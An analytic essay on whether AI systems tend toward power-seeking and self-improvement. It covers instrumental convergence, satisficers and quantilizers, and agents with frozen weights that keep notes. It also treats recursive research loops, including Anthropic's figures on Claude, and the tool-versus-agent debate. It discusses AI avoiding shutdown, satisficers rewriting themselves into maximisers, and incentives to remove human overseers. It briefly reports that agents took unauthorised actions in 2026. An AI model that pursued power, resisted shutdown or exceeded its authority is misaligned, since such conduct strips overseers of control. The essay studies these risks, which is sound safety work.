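In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much of his time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve its own mind, because that would delay the milk.

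To test the thesis more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and a choice among $n$ actions. He asks whether we should expect it to pick a particular kind of action more often than chance, or $1/n$. He finds a bias towards actions that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

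Gallow's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that desires are random. Most of the desires in his space don't resemble anything a company would ask for, because they assign arbitrary values to complete ways the world could be. Companies ask for things like higher profits or faster software, and money and computing power are useful for those goals. Gallow accepts that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random, but he sets the point aside. It could support either side, because developers may choose goals that make self-improvement more attractive than random ones would, but they can also choose short errands like the milk delivery.

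In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) focuses on the difference between seeking some power and disempowering humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that to show AI will probably cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that its desire for power outweighs everything else it values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't usually destroy their rivals.

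Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. In the example of the fork, give Dreamland ten places to stay and keep A and B on the right. If all twelve places have different rewards, the highest is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave like this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, we can't predict their behaviour by counting states, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown fails too.

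The second possibility is much more plausible, and it is a serious problem for using the theorem to predict what real AI will do. But it doesn't undermine Omohundro's simpler observation. A robot that wants to win at chess can't win in Dreamland or when it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both. We can see this only if we know what the agent wants. This is Thorstad's point, since the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, who can influence what it wants. Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that designers do try to specify good rewards but may find it hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

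An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources more directly. As Thorstad describes it, a superintelligent agent controls a universe divided into regions. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region, it will take resources from there whenever they would yield more value elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to how he treats coffee beans. In the model, the agent also has some way to act in every region, which a passively safe system would not have.

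### A goal that is easy to satisfy

If unlimited ambition is the problem, designers might ask for less. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set target, whereas a maximiser looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that the lower ambition gives little protection. Suppose that the utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9. A 90% chance of making ten paperclips is enough, because $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent has no need to use up the planet. But a maximiser with the same abilities would make at least as many on average:

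$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser acts}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer acts}].$$

If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it can usually also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser or building one. If it can easily rewrite its own code, this might be the simplest way to do so.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. She knows that she would take the 9, because that meets her target. Before the toss, her expected number is therefore

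$$\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5,$$

which is too low. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and could expect $\tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9$, which is just enough, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

Other readers objected that the designer should put the limit inside the utility function, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing. Sally would then expect 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself, so she would have no reason to do it. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Its problem is that it can never be quite certain it has finished. If it is 99% sure of having nine paperclips and otherwise has none, its expected utility is 8.91. Counting them again might make it 99.9% sure and raise this to 8.991, and it could then install a camera to become surer still.

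A designer could combine the two ideas and let the agent stop once its expected capped utility reached 8.9, which would end the counting at about 99% certainty. The agent could still pick any of many adequate plans, and one of them might be to build a machine that goes on making paperclips after the agent has stopped. Armstrong's conclusion that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers goes too far, since a plan can be acceptable to an agent without being likely. One reader suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest plans because people are less likely to resist them. The argument also depends on Omohundro's conditions, so it doesn't apply to a wing optimiser that stops after reducing drag by 5% and can't turn itself into anything else.

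Yudkowsky's proposal for task-directed AI would limit the AI's tasks as well as its ambition. People would give a powerful AI a series of orders, each of which it could complete with limited effort and resources. "Bring me a quart of milk by noon" is such an order, but "make sure nobody runs out of milk" is not. This fits the inequality $n\Delta > k$, because an agent with one short errand gains little from lengthy self-improvement. But the agent could put unlimited effort into even the milk order if it tried to make success as certain as possible, for example by sending a second robot to a different shop. So the designer also has to limit how hard the agent searches for a better plan.

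### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a precise way to do this. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and according to its *New paper* (2015), she was concerned about utility functions that leave out something people care about. For instance, an AI that maximises its stock market winnings might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't count crashes as bad.

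A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, $D$, which gives the probability of each action under some source that people already trust, such as ordinary human traders. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from those in proportion to their original probabilities. If $q = 1$, it imitates the traders, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over everything the traders might conceivably do.

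The safety guarantee follows in two lines. An action in the top fraction becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, and the other actions become impossible, so the quantilizer's probabilities $Q$ satisfy $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does. The expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

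The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is, so it covers harms that the designers never thought of, as long as the base distribution rarely causes them.

Suppose human traders choose with equal probability among 10,000 plans, one of which would cause a crash costing \$1 billion. Their expected harm per choice is \$100,000. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest expected profit. In the worst case the crash plan is one of them, so the chance of a crash is 1% and the expected harm is \$10 million, which equals the bound. If the crash plan has the highest expected profit, a maximiser picks it every time, at a cost of \$1 billion.

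The quantilizer gives up little profit in return. If the profits follow a bell curve, the average plan in the top 1% earns about 2.7 standard deviations more than the traders' average, while the best of 10,000 plans earns about 3.9 more.

The guarantee also limits Armstrong's problem. If ordinary traders would hardly ever respond to a trading problem by building a maximiser, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will do so at most a hundred times as often as they would. A satisficer has no such limit, because its definition doesn't specify how it chooses among adequate plans.

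But the bound weakens with repeated use. If the crash plan is in the top 1% and a fund uses the quantilizer independently on 250 trading days, the chance of at least one crash is about 92%, compared with about 2.5% for the human traders. The result is worse if a system quantilizes each step of a long plan separately. With $q = 0.1$, a sequence of ten steps could become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but the system then has to judge complete plans in advance.

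Hard tasks are a more basic difficulty. Let $p$ be the probability that a plan from the base distribution succeeds, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that it causes a catastrophe. To make success likely, the designer needs $q$ to be about as small as $p$, and then the guarantee is only that the chance of catastrophe is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

Suppose that one in a hundred of an engineer's designs for a bracket is good enough, and one in a billion is catastrophic. The quantilizer's risk is then at most one in ten million. But suppose that only one human plan in a billion would stop every other developer from building dangerous AI. If catastrophic plans are equally common, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Quantilizers are therefore well suited to valuable work that people could nearly do themselves, but much less useful for preventing others from building dangerous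 AI. The condition $\varepsilon \ll p$, which means that successes must be much more common than disasters, resembles the requirement $u < d$.

The guarantee also assumes that engineers can build a quantilizer, and a commenter in Forethought's newsletter considers how to train one an open problem. A language model trained on human writing might provide a base distribution, but engineers would have to estimate how often it proposes disastrous actions, and rare disasters are the hardest to estimate. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents that have no utility function at all, partly because there may be no utility function good enough to make a very capable system behave morally.

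### Frozen weights and a store of notes

A simpler reason to doubt that today's AI would improve itself is that developers normally fix a network's weights before release, so using the network doesn't change it. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* concludes that such a network can't take over anything, because it can't form new memories, and so can't keep track of which steps of a plan it has carried out, and because it can only respond to one prompt at a time.

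This is correct for a network that receives each question with no record of the previous ones. But developers can easily keep a record outside the weights. Let $w$ be the frozen weights, $x_t$ the new input at step $t$, and $m_t$ a file of notes. An agent works roughly like this:

$$y_t = f_w(x_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = (m_t,\, y_t).$$

A network with frozen weights can still carry out a plan with several stages if the surrounding software keeps notes for it. At each step the network reads the notes and the new input, and the software adds the network's output to the notes. If the notes include "step three finished", the next output can be step four. A person who can't form new memories can follow a long recipe in the same way, by ticking off each line. The AI agents that companies already sell depend on such notes.

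A store of notes also allows a limited kind of self-improvement. An agent that keeps making mistakes in arithmetic can write a calculator program, save it, and add a note to use it in future. This makes it better at arithmetic without changing its weights. It can also record which methods failed, or rewrite the instructions it reads at the start of each task. People can read most of these improvements, unlike changes to weights, though there may be too many notes for anyone to check. The improvements are limited by how much the network can read at a time and by its ability to write useful notes and follow them.

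Freezing a system's weights rules out the most direct form of self-improvement, in which the system changes its own network. An agent could get around this only if it had access to the weights or to enough computing power to train another network, and a developer can withhold both. Developers who use AI to build its successor deliberately provide that access, which is a separate problem.

The frozen-weights argument is sound for narrow systems, but mainly because they are narrow. GraphCast, a weather model with frozen weights, makes long forecasts by using each prediction as input for the next. This gives it a kind of memory, but that memory can hold only weather data. A language model with frozen weights can write a plan in its notes. If its developers want short tasks to keep the incentive for self-improvement low, they also have to erase or inspect those notes between tasks, because otherwise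 a series of short tasks can become one long project.

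## Limited tools that help build stronger systems

A system with no reason to improve itself can still help people build a better one. Chip designers use software to arrange the circuits on new chips, and AI companies use those chips to train stronger models. The design software has no goals and never changes itself, so Omohundro's argument about why systems would improve themselves doesn't apply to it. Locking its code wouldn't stop people from using it to design better chips. The danger depends on how much such tools speed up AI research, and on whether faster research produces tools that speed it up even more.

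### UberTool

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 about whether an AI could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson began with ordinary tools. One tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second, and tools can form a loop in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the loop is short and each step helps a lot, the tools improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

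Hanson then asked readers to imagine being investors considering a plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a promising set of tools that aid one another and will spend millions improving them. It will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

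The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have understood an important invention so early. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. According to Hanson, effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would not.

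Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail, but for reasons he thought wouldn't apply to AI. Suppose Engelbart expects word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is only 2%, because the software can't think of good sentences or arguments. A company also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates just 1% of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

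Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If an initial gain $g$ leads to a second gain $k$ times as large, which leads to a third by the same factor, and so on, the gains add up to

$$g\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-k} \quad \text{when } k < 1.$$

With $k = 0.2$, a 50% gain levels off at 62.5%. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total gain grows without limit. Yudkowsky thought that ordinary computer tools had a $k$ far below 1, because people still did nearly all the creative work. He expected a different result from a tool that was a mind and could take over more and more of that work.

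The two men agreed about ordinary tools, which favours the optimists. A wing optimiser, for example, contributes nothing to the thinking behind its successor. The harder case is a tool that can do some of that thinking but not all of it, such as a language model that writes software.

### Research without a self-modifying agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains how limited tools could speed up AI research without any system modifying itself. AI research consists of many tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Specialised tools can take over these tasks one by one while people describe what they want and judge the results. Each hour of human work then yields more progress, and Drexler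 sees no obvious limit to this. He argues that putting all of this work inside one self-modifying agent would be harder and bring no advantage.

Drexler finds this reassuring, because developers can test each tool separately, and a tool optimised for one task has no resources to spare for plotting. But his argument also helps the pessimists, who claim that limited systems tend to become more capable and need to explain why this would happen to systems without ambitions or any knowledge of themselves. If people can use a set of passively safe tools to build a general system that isn't passively safe, the limits on the tools do nothing to prevent it. Drexler largely accepts this, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe agents. He also says automated research would make AGI easier to build, and that somebody will probably build it unless others actively prevent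 them.

How quickly this happens depends partly on delays. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including the people in it, and treats the delay between an improvement and the better research that results as a separate quantity. If each round of improvement makes research 5% more productive and takes a month, productivity rises by about 80% in a year. If a round takes a year, it rises by only 5%. In the model, the feedback loop can be strong even with many people in it, as long as they can evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently, so human involvement doesn't guarantee slow progress.

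### From chip layout to AlphaEvolve

The narrowest tools in AI research each search for good designs of one kind. In neural architecture search, a program proposes many networks that differ, for example, in the number of layers or how the layers connect. It trains each one briefly and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Chip-layout programs place blocks of circuitry so that the wires between them are short. These programs output only a network design or a floor plan, so they are as passively safe as the wing optimiser.

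The contributions of these tools are hard to compare. Nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand, so modern AI wouldn't exist without narrow design software. But engineers have relied on such software for decades, and it has not caused runaway progress. Architecture search looked more dramatic at first, and Drexler cited work from 2017 as evidence that the automation of AI research was speeding up sharply. Yet human researchers designed the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models.

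AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, works on a wider range of problems. Language models suggest changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to develop further. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it also made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Optimising such routines used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. These are Google's own figures.

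The difference between 23% and 1% is easy to explain. If a routine takes up a fraction $f$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times faster, the saving is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

With $s = 1.23$, the bracket is about 0.187. For the saving to be 1%, $f$ must be about 0.053, so the routine probably took up about a twentieth of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, a 100-day training run would still have taken about 95 days. The actual improvement reduces it to 99. Alexander Novikov of Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that his team tries to pick the routines where a speed-up will have the most impact, so speeding up a routine chosen at random would presumably have saved even less.

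A saving of this kind also doesn't automatically lead to another. Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A compiler that processes its own code might become 50% faster, but it won't get any better at finding improvements, so processing the code again would bring no further gain. AlphaEvolve has better prospects, because it can move on to other routines and its successors can use stronger language models. But those models are stronger mainly for other reasons, and the day saved in training contributes very little.

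### Claude's share in building Claude

The largest claims come from Anthropic, which uses Claude throughout its research. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* published several of the company's own measurements:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
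| Speed-up Claude achieved in a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often Claude suggested a better next step than a researcher who had taken a detour | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its shared codebase. More of it doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

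Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude has achieved a 52-fold speed-up, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, and Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mean the company can train its real models 52 times faster. The test does show that Claude has become far better than people at one well-defined part of research.

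Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. For the last measure in the table, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and a separate copy of Claude judged the alternatives. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals.

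Anthropic gave Claude much more freedom in one experiment, which asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97%, after 800 hours of work in total and about \$18,000 worth of computing. The agents were excellent at raising the score, but people had defined it, as they do for AlphaEvolve. People had also chosen the problem, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

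Amdahl's law shows how much these gains could matter overall. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a project and that nothing else gets faster. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/8} \approx 1.54.$$

If coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it 52 times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.65 times faster. Speeding up coding alone can never raise that figure above 1.67. The 40% is an assumption, and the other 60% will also shrink as Claude takes over more experiments. But other obstacles appear as coding gets faster. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and its staff now come up with more ideas than they can pursue.

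Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because each researcher could direct far more work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to AI development, but predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring increasing repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. The two predictions differ over whether the gains from each round of improvement shrink, which depends on the size of Yudkowsky's $k$.

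### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate something close to it. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without further growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Their basic measure is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Progress accelerates only if a 1% rise in efficiency makes new improvements arrive more than 1% faster.

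Higher efficiency affects later research in two ways. Existing discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Let $a$ be the percentage change in the rate of new improvements that comes directly from a 1% rise in efficiency. Let $c$ be the percentage by which the same rise increases AI capability, and $b$ the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability speeds up research. The condition is then

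$$a + bc > 1.$$

Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put $a$ well below 1, because ideas become harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on how much the AI adds. If, for example, $a = 0.4$ and $b = c = 0.7$, the sum is 0.89 and progress gradually slows. If better AI tools raise $b$ to 0.9, the sum becomes 1.03 and progress accelerates. A modest improvement in research tools can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress if the loop is already near the threshold. The values can fall again if research runs short of data, computing power for experiments, or human judgement.

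To apply this to real models, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came out. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of about 2.4, while the required 15% compounds to about 4.

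By this estimate the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but there is evidence it has been getting stronger. The estimate is also very uncertain. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be too high for the reasons Anthropic gives. In a note for METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of leading AI models, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

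In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI took over software research completely. They add a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is compatible with this because it describes research that people still direct. Together, the two results suggest that the last tasks left to people matter much more than their share of the work would indicate. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, when he wrote that automating one operation while people still control many others is only a marginal improvement.

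### Narrow tools or general models

The evidence for a strong loop comes almost entirely from general models. AlphaEvolve has a narrow job, but language models supply its ideas, much as Gemini supplied AlphaProof's training problems. Claude helps with many parts of research because its abilities are broad. Narrow tools have been essential to chips, but their contribution has been slow and gives little reason to expect sudden acceleration. So the research loop is weak evidence that narrow systems lead to dangerous ones, and much better evidence that general systems lead to stronger general systems.

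A coding assistant that can act only with a person's approval can still help that person build a successor that doesn't need approval. A model that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else can also help build a successor without its limits. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will improve quickly at research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Such a model might be passively safe and still help design systems that are not.

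Better research tools would also weaken Aguirre's proposed cap on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in the seven years to 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If the same rate held for the largest models, after three years an unchanged cap would permit the equivalent of about 17 times as much training as at the start. The rate may be lower for large models, since some algorithmic gains depend on scale. But a government that allowed AI tools in AI research would probably have to keep lowering the cap, and do so faster as the tools improved.

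## Systems that answer and systems that act

A coding assistant that needs a person's approval for everything it does has little autonomy, however broad and competent it is. Developers can impose this limit on a general model without removing any of its abilities, so it is the easiest limit to apply and to lift. If a system that only answers questions were much safer than one that acts, and nearly as useful, people could have most of the benefits of general AI without making it narrow. Critics doubt that such a system would be that safe, and they doubt even more that anyone would keep it limited to answering questions.

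### Showing the route or driving it

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces his argument. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each one by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation,

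$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(A, D),$$

which finds the action $A$ that scores highest on some measure $P$, given the data $D$. A tool then displays $A^*$ with an explanation, whereas an agent carries it out.

Programmers can keep these two steps apart in nearly all existing software, and Karnofsky expected they could do the same with AGI. He thought a general AI in tool mode would be extraordinarily useful and would have no reason to trick its user. Some people objected that it would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and, if more would help, print what to collect and why. Others said somebody would build agents anyway to gain power. Karnofsky answered that this called for security measures to stop them, because people that reckless wouldn't use a theory of safe goals even if they had one.

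Google Maps is a poor test of his idea because it has two limits. It leaves the driving to a person, and it can consider only roads. If engineers connected it to a self-driving car, the combination would be an agent, but the planner could still plan only routes. Its safety may therefore come mostly from its narrowness. The only limit on a general planner in tool mode is that it leaves the action to a person. If a company asks it how to raise profits, the highest-scoring plan may do serious harm that the summary leaves out. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the planner ranks plans only by their effect on profits.

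In tool mode, safety depends on how well people can check the answer. One reader of the post imagined a program that works out how to achieve peace on earth and then displays "press Enter for achieving peace". In this scenario, the user presses Enter, and two years later no people are left. A driver can look at a map to see whether a route makes sense, but nobody can check a plan for the whole world that way.

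In an earlier post that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. He said it must plan what to learn, pick an answer out of all the possible ones, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough to be useful. Karnofsky found this argument vague and said it didn't address the comparison with existing software.

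Yudkowsky is right that something has to guide a search. A route planner might first examine the roads that lead towards the destination. But a rule about which roads to examine doesn't give the program any goals about what happens on them. His argument is stronger when the search is broad enough to include the outside world. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the same dispute, quotes a passage from Bostrom about software that plans its own search and comes up with a plan to acquire more computers and eliminate anyone who might interrupt it. Gwern says this seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

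### What approval costs

Gwern focuses mainly on what people will choose. He expects them to choose agents, because people who ask for directions want to arrive without driving, and people who ask for advice on shares want to make money.

Agents are also faster because they don't wait for a person to approve each decision. Amdahl's law applies to approval as it does to research. If a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time each decision takes, a better machine can never make the whole process more than $1/h$ times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which a program buys and sells shares within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay ($h = 1/2$), the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast the program becomes. A competitor without an overseer doesn't have this limit.

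The incentive to remove the overseer grows as the machine improves. If approval takes a time $H$ and the machine takes $M$, removing approval speeds up the process by

$$\frac{H+M}{M} = 1 + \frac{H}{M}.$$

If the machine's work and the approval each take a minute, approval doubles the total time. If the work takes only one second and approval still takes a minute, approval makes the task take 61 times as long.

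The overseer may also become less useful over time. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people won by choosing well among the moves their programs suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, players increasingly won because the person on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. An overseer who can no longer tell good moves from bad ones causes delays and errors without making the system safer.

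Chess is unusually well suited to removing people from decisions, because both players agree on what counts as winning and a lost game harms nobody. By contrast, an overseer who can't improve an AI's plan to cut a hospital's costs may still notice that it would close the only maternity ward.

These calculations also assume that somebody approves every action. Suppose an agent takes a second per action, approval takes a minute, and only one action in a hundred is risky enough to need it. The average time per action is then 1.6 seconds, compared with one second under full autonomy and 61 seconds if a person approves everything. But something has to pick out the risky actions, and if an AI does this, safety depends on that AI's judgement. In slow work such as drug trials, a minute for approval adds little delay.

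### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. A laboratory might want to know the lowest concentration at which a chemical kills a certain kind of cell. If the answer lies somewhere between 0 and 1,024 units and every test gives a clear result, a system that chooses its tests can start at 512 and halve the range each time. It needs ten tests to find the answer to the nearest unit, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A system that learns from randomly chosen concentrations needs a thousand or more. In general, to reduce the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the range takes about

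$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ chosen tests, but on the order of }\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ random ones.}$$

Gwern gives many examples from machine learning. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman only when it played against itself and could explore positions that no human game contained. A robot arm needs practice even more, because a collection of random movements would probably not include a single successful grip.

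But Gwern counts as actions many things that need no autonomy in the ordinary sense, such as a network's choice of which parts of a text to focus on, how long to compute, and which stored examples to train on. None of these affects anything outside the computer. AlphaProof learned by trial and error against a proof checker, yet at the Olympiad it could only output proofs. Similarly, a tool could print the next concentration to test and leave a technician to run the experiment, as Karnofsky suggested. The laboratory would still need only ten tests, though it would have to wait for the technician. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to let systems choose what to study, but a weaker reason to let them act in the world. The argument for letting them act is strongest for jobs like controlling a robot arm, where nobody could approve thousands of small movements one by one.

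Sometimes the same change makes a system both more useful and more dangerous. YouTube's recommendation system performed better because it learned to change people's behaviour as well as predict it. It used to choose recommendations by predicting the next video somebody would watch. YouTube then switched to a reinforcement learning method that takes account of what its recommendations lead to later. Gwern quotes the work's lead author, who called it the biggest improvement from a single launch in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

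### Whether agents can always match tools

Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can decline to act and just communicate, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. Let $\Pi_{\text{tool}}$ be the set of ways a tool can behave and $\Pi_{\text{agent}}$ the larger set open to an agent, and let $V$ measure performance. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi).$$

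The proof is correct, but it is about the best possible performance and not about safety. If $c(\pi)$ is the harm that a way of behaving does, the same reasoning gives

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} c(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} c(\pi),$$

so the worst agent is at least as harmful as the worst tool. A larger set of options includes better ones and worse ones.

Training also rarely produces the best possible agent. Gwern acknowledges this by adding the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting. An agent that books flights could plausibly learn this, because its mistakes are common, minor and easy to notice. An agent that runs a power station can't learn from experience which rare actions cause a meltdown without causing meltdowns. It would have to learn from simulations or written warnings, and engineers would have no direct way to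 test whether it had learned enough.

### From chatbots to agents

Most of the research that Gwern cites dates from 2015 to 2019, so the years since then are a fair test of his prediction. At the start of 2023 the best-known general AI systems were chatbots, which answered questions and left any action to the user. By 2025 the leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The Singapore Consensus, whose lead author was also the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recorded that agent deployment rose sharply that year.

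By May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from very little at the start of 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and builds its own work around it, so most organisations have probably changed much less. But the change is in the direction Gwern predicted, and for the predicted reason, since human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company.

Gwern also expected that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents. The insurance industry shows some sign of this. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI, and that one recent industry paper attributes a new coverage problem to the rapid spread of agents. During 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, according to DCNews' *Yoshua Bengio, unul dintre pionierii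 AI, compară momentul actual al inteligenței artificiale*.

AlphaFold and the AI weather models are still tools that only answer. The ability to act would add little to their usefulness, because people who use a weather model only need its forecast. The pressure that Gwern describes is strongest on general models, because developers can easily turn them into agents.

### A collection of bounded services

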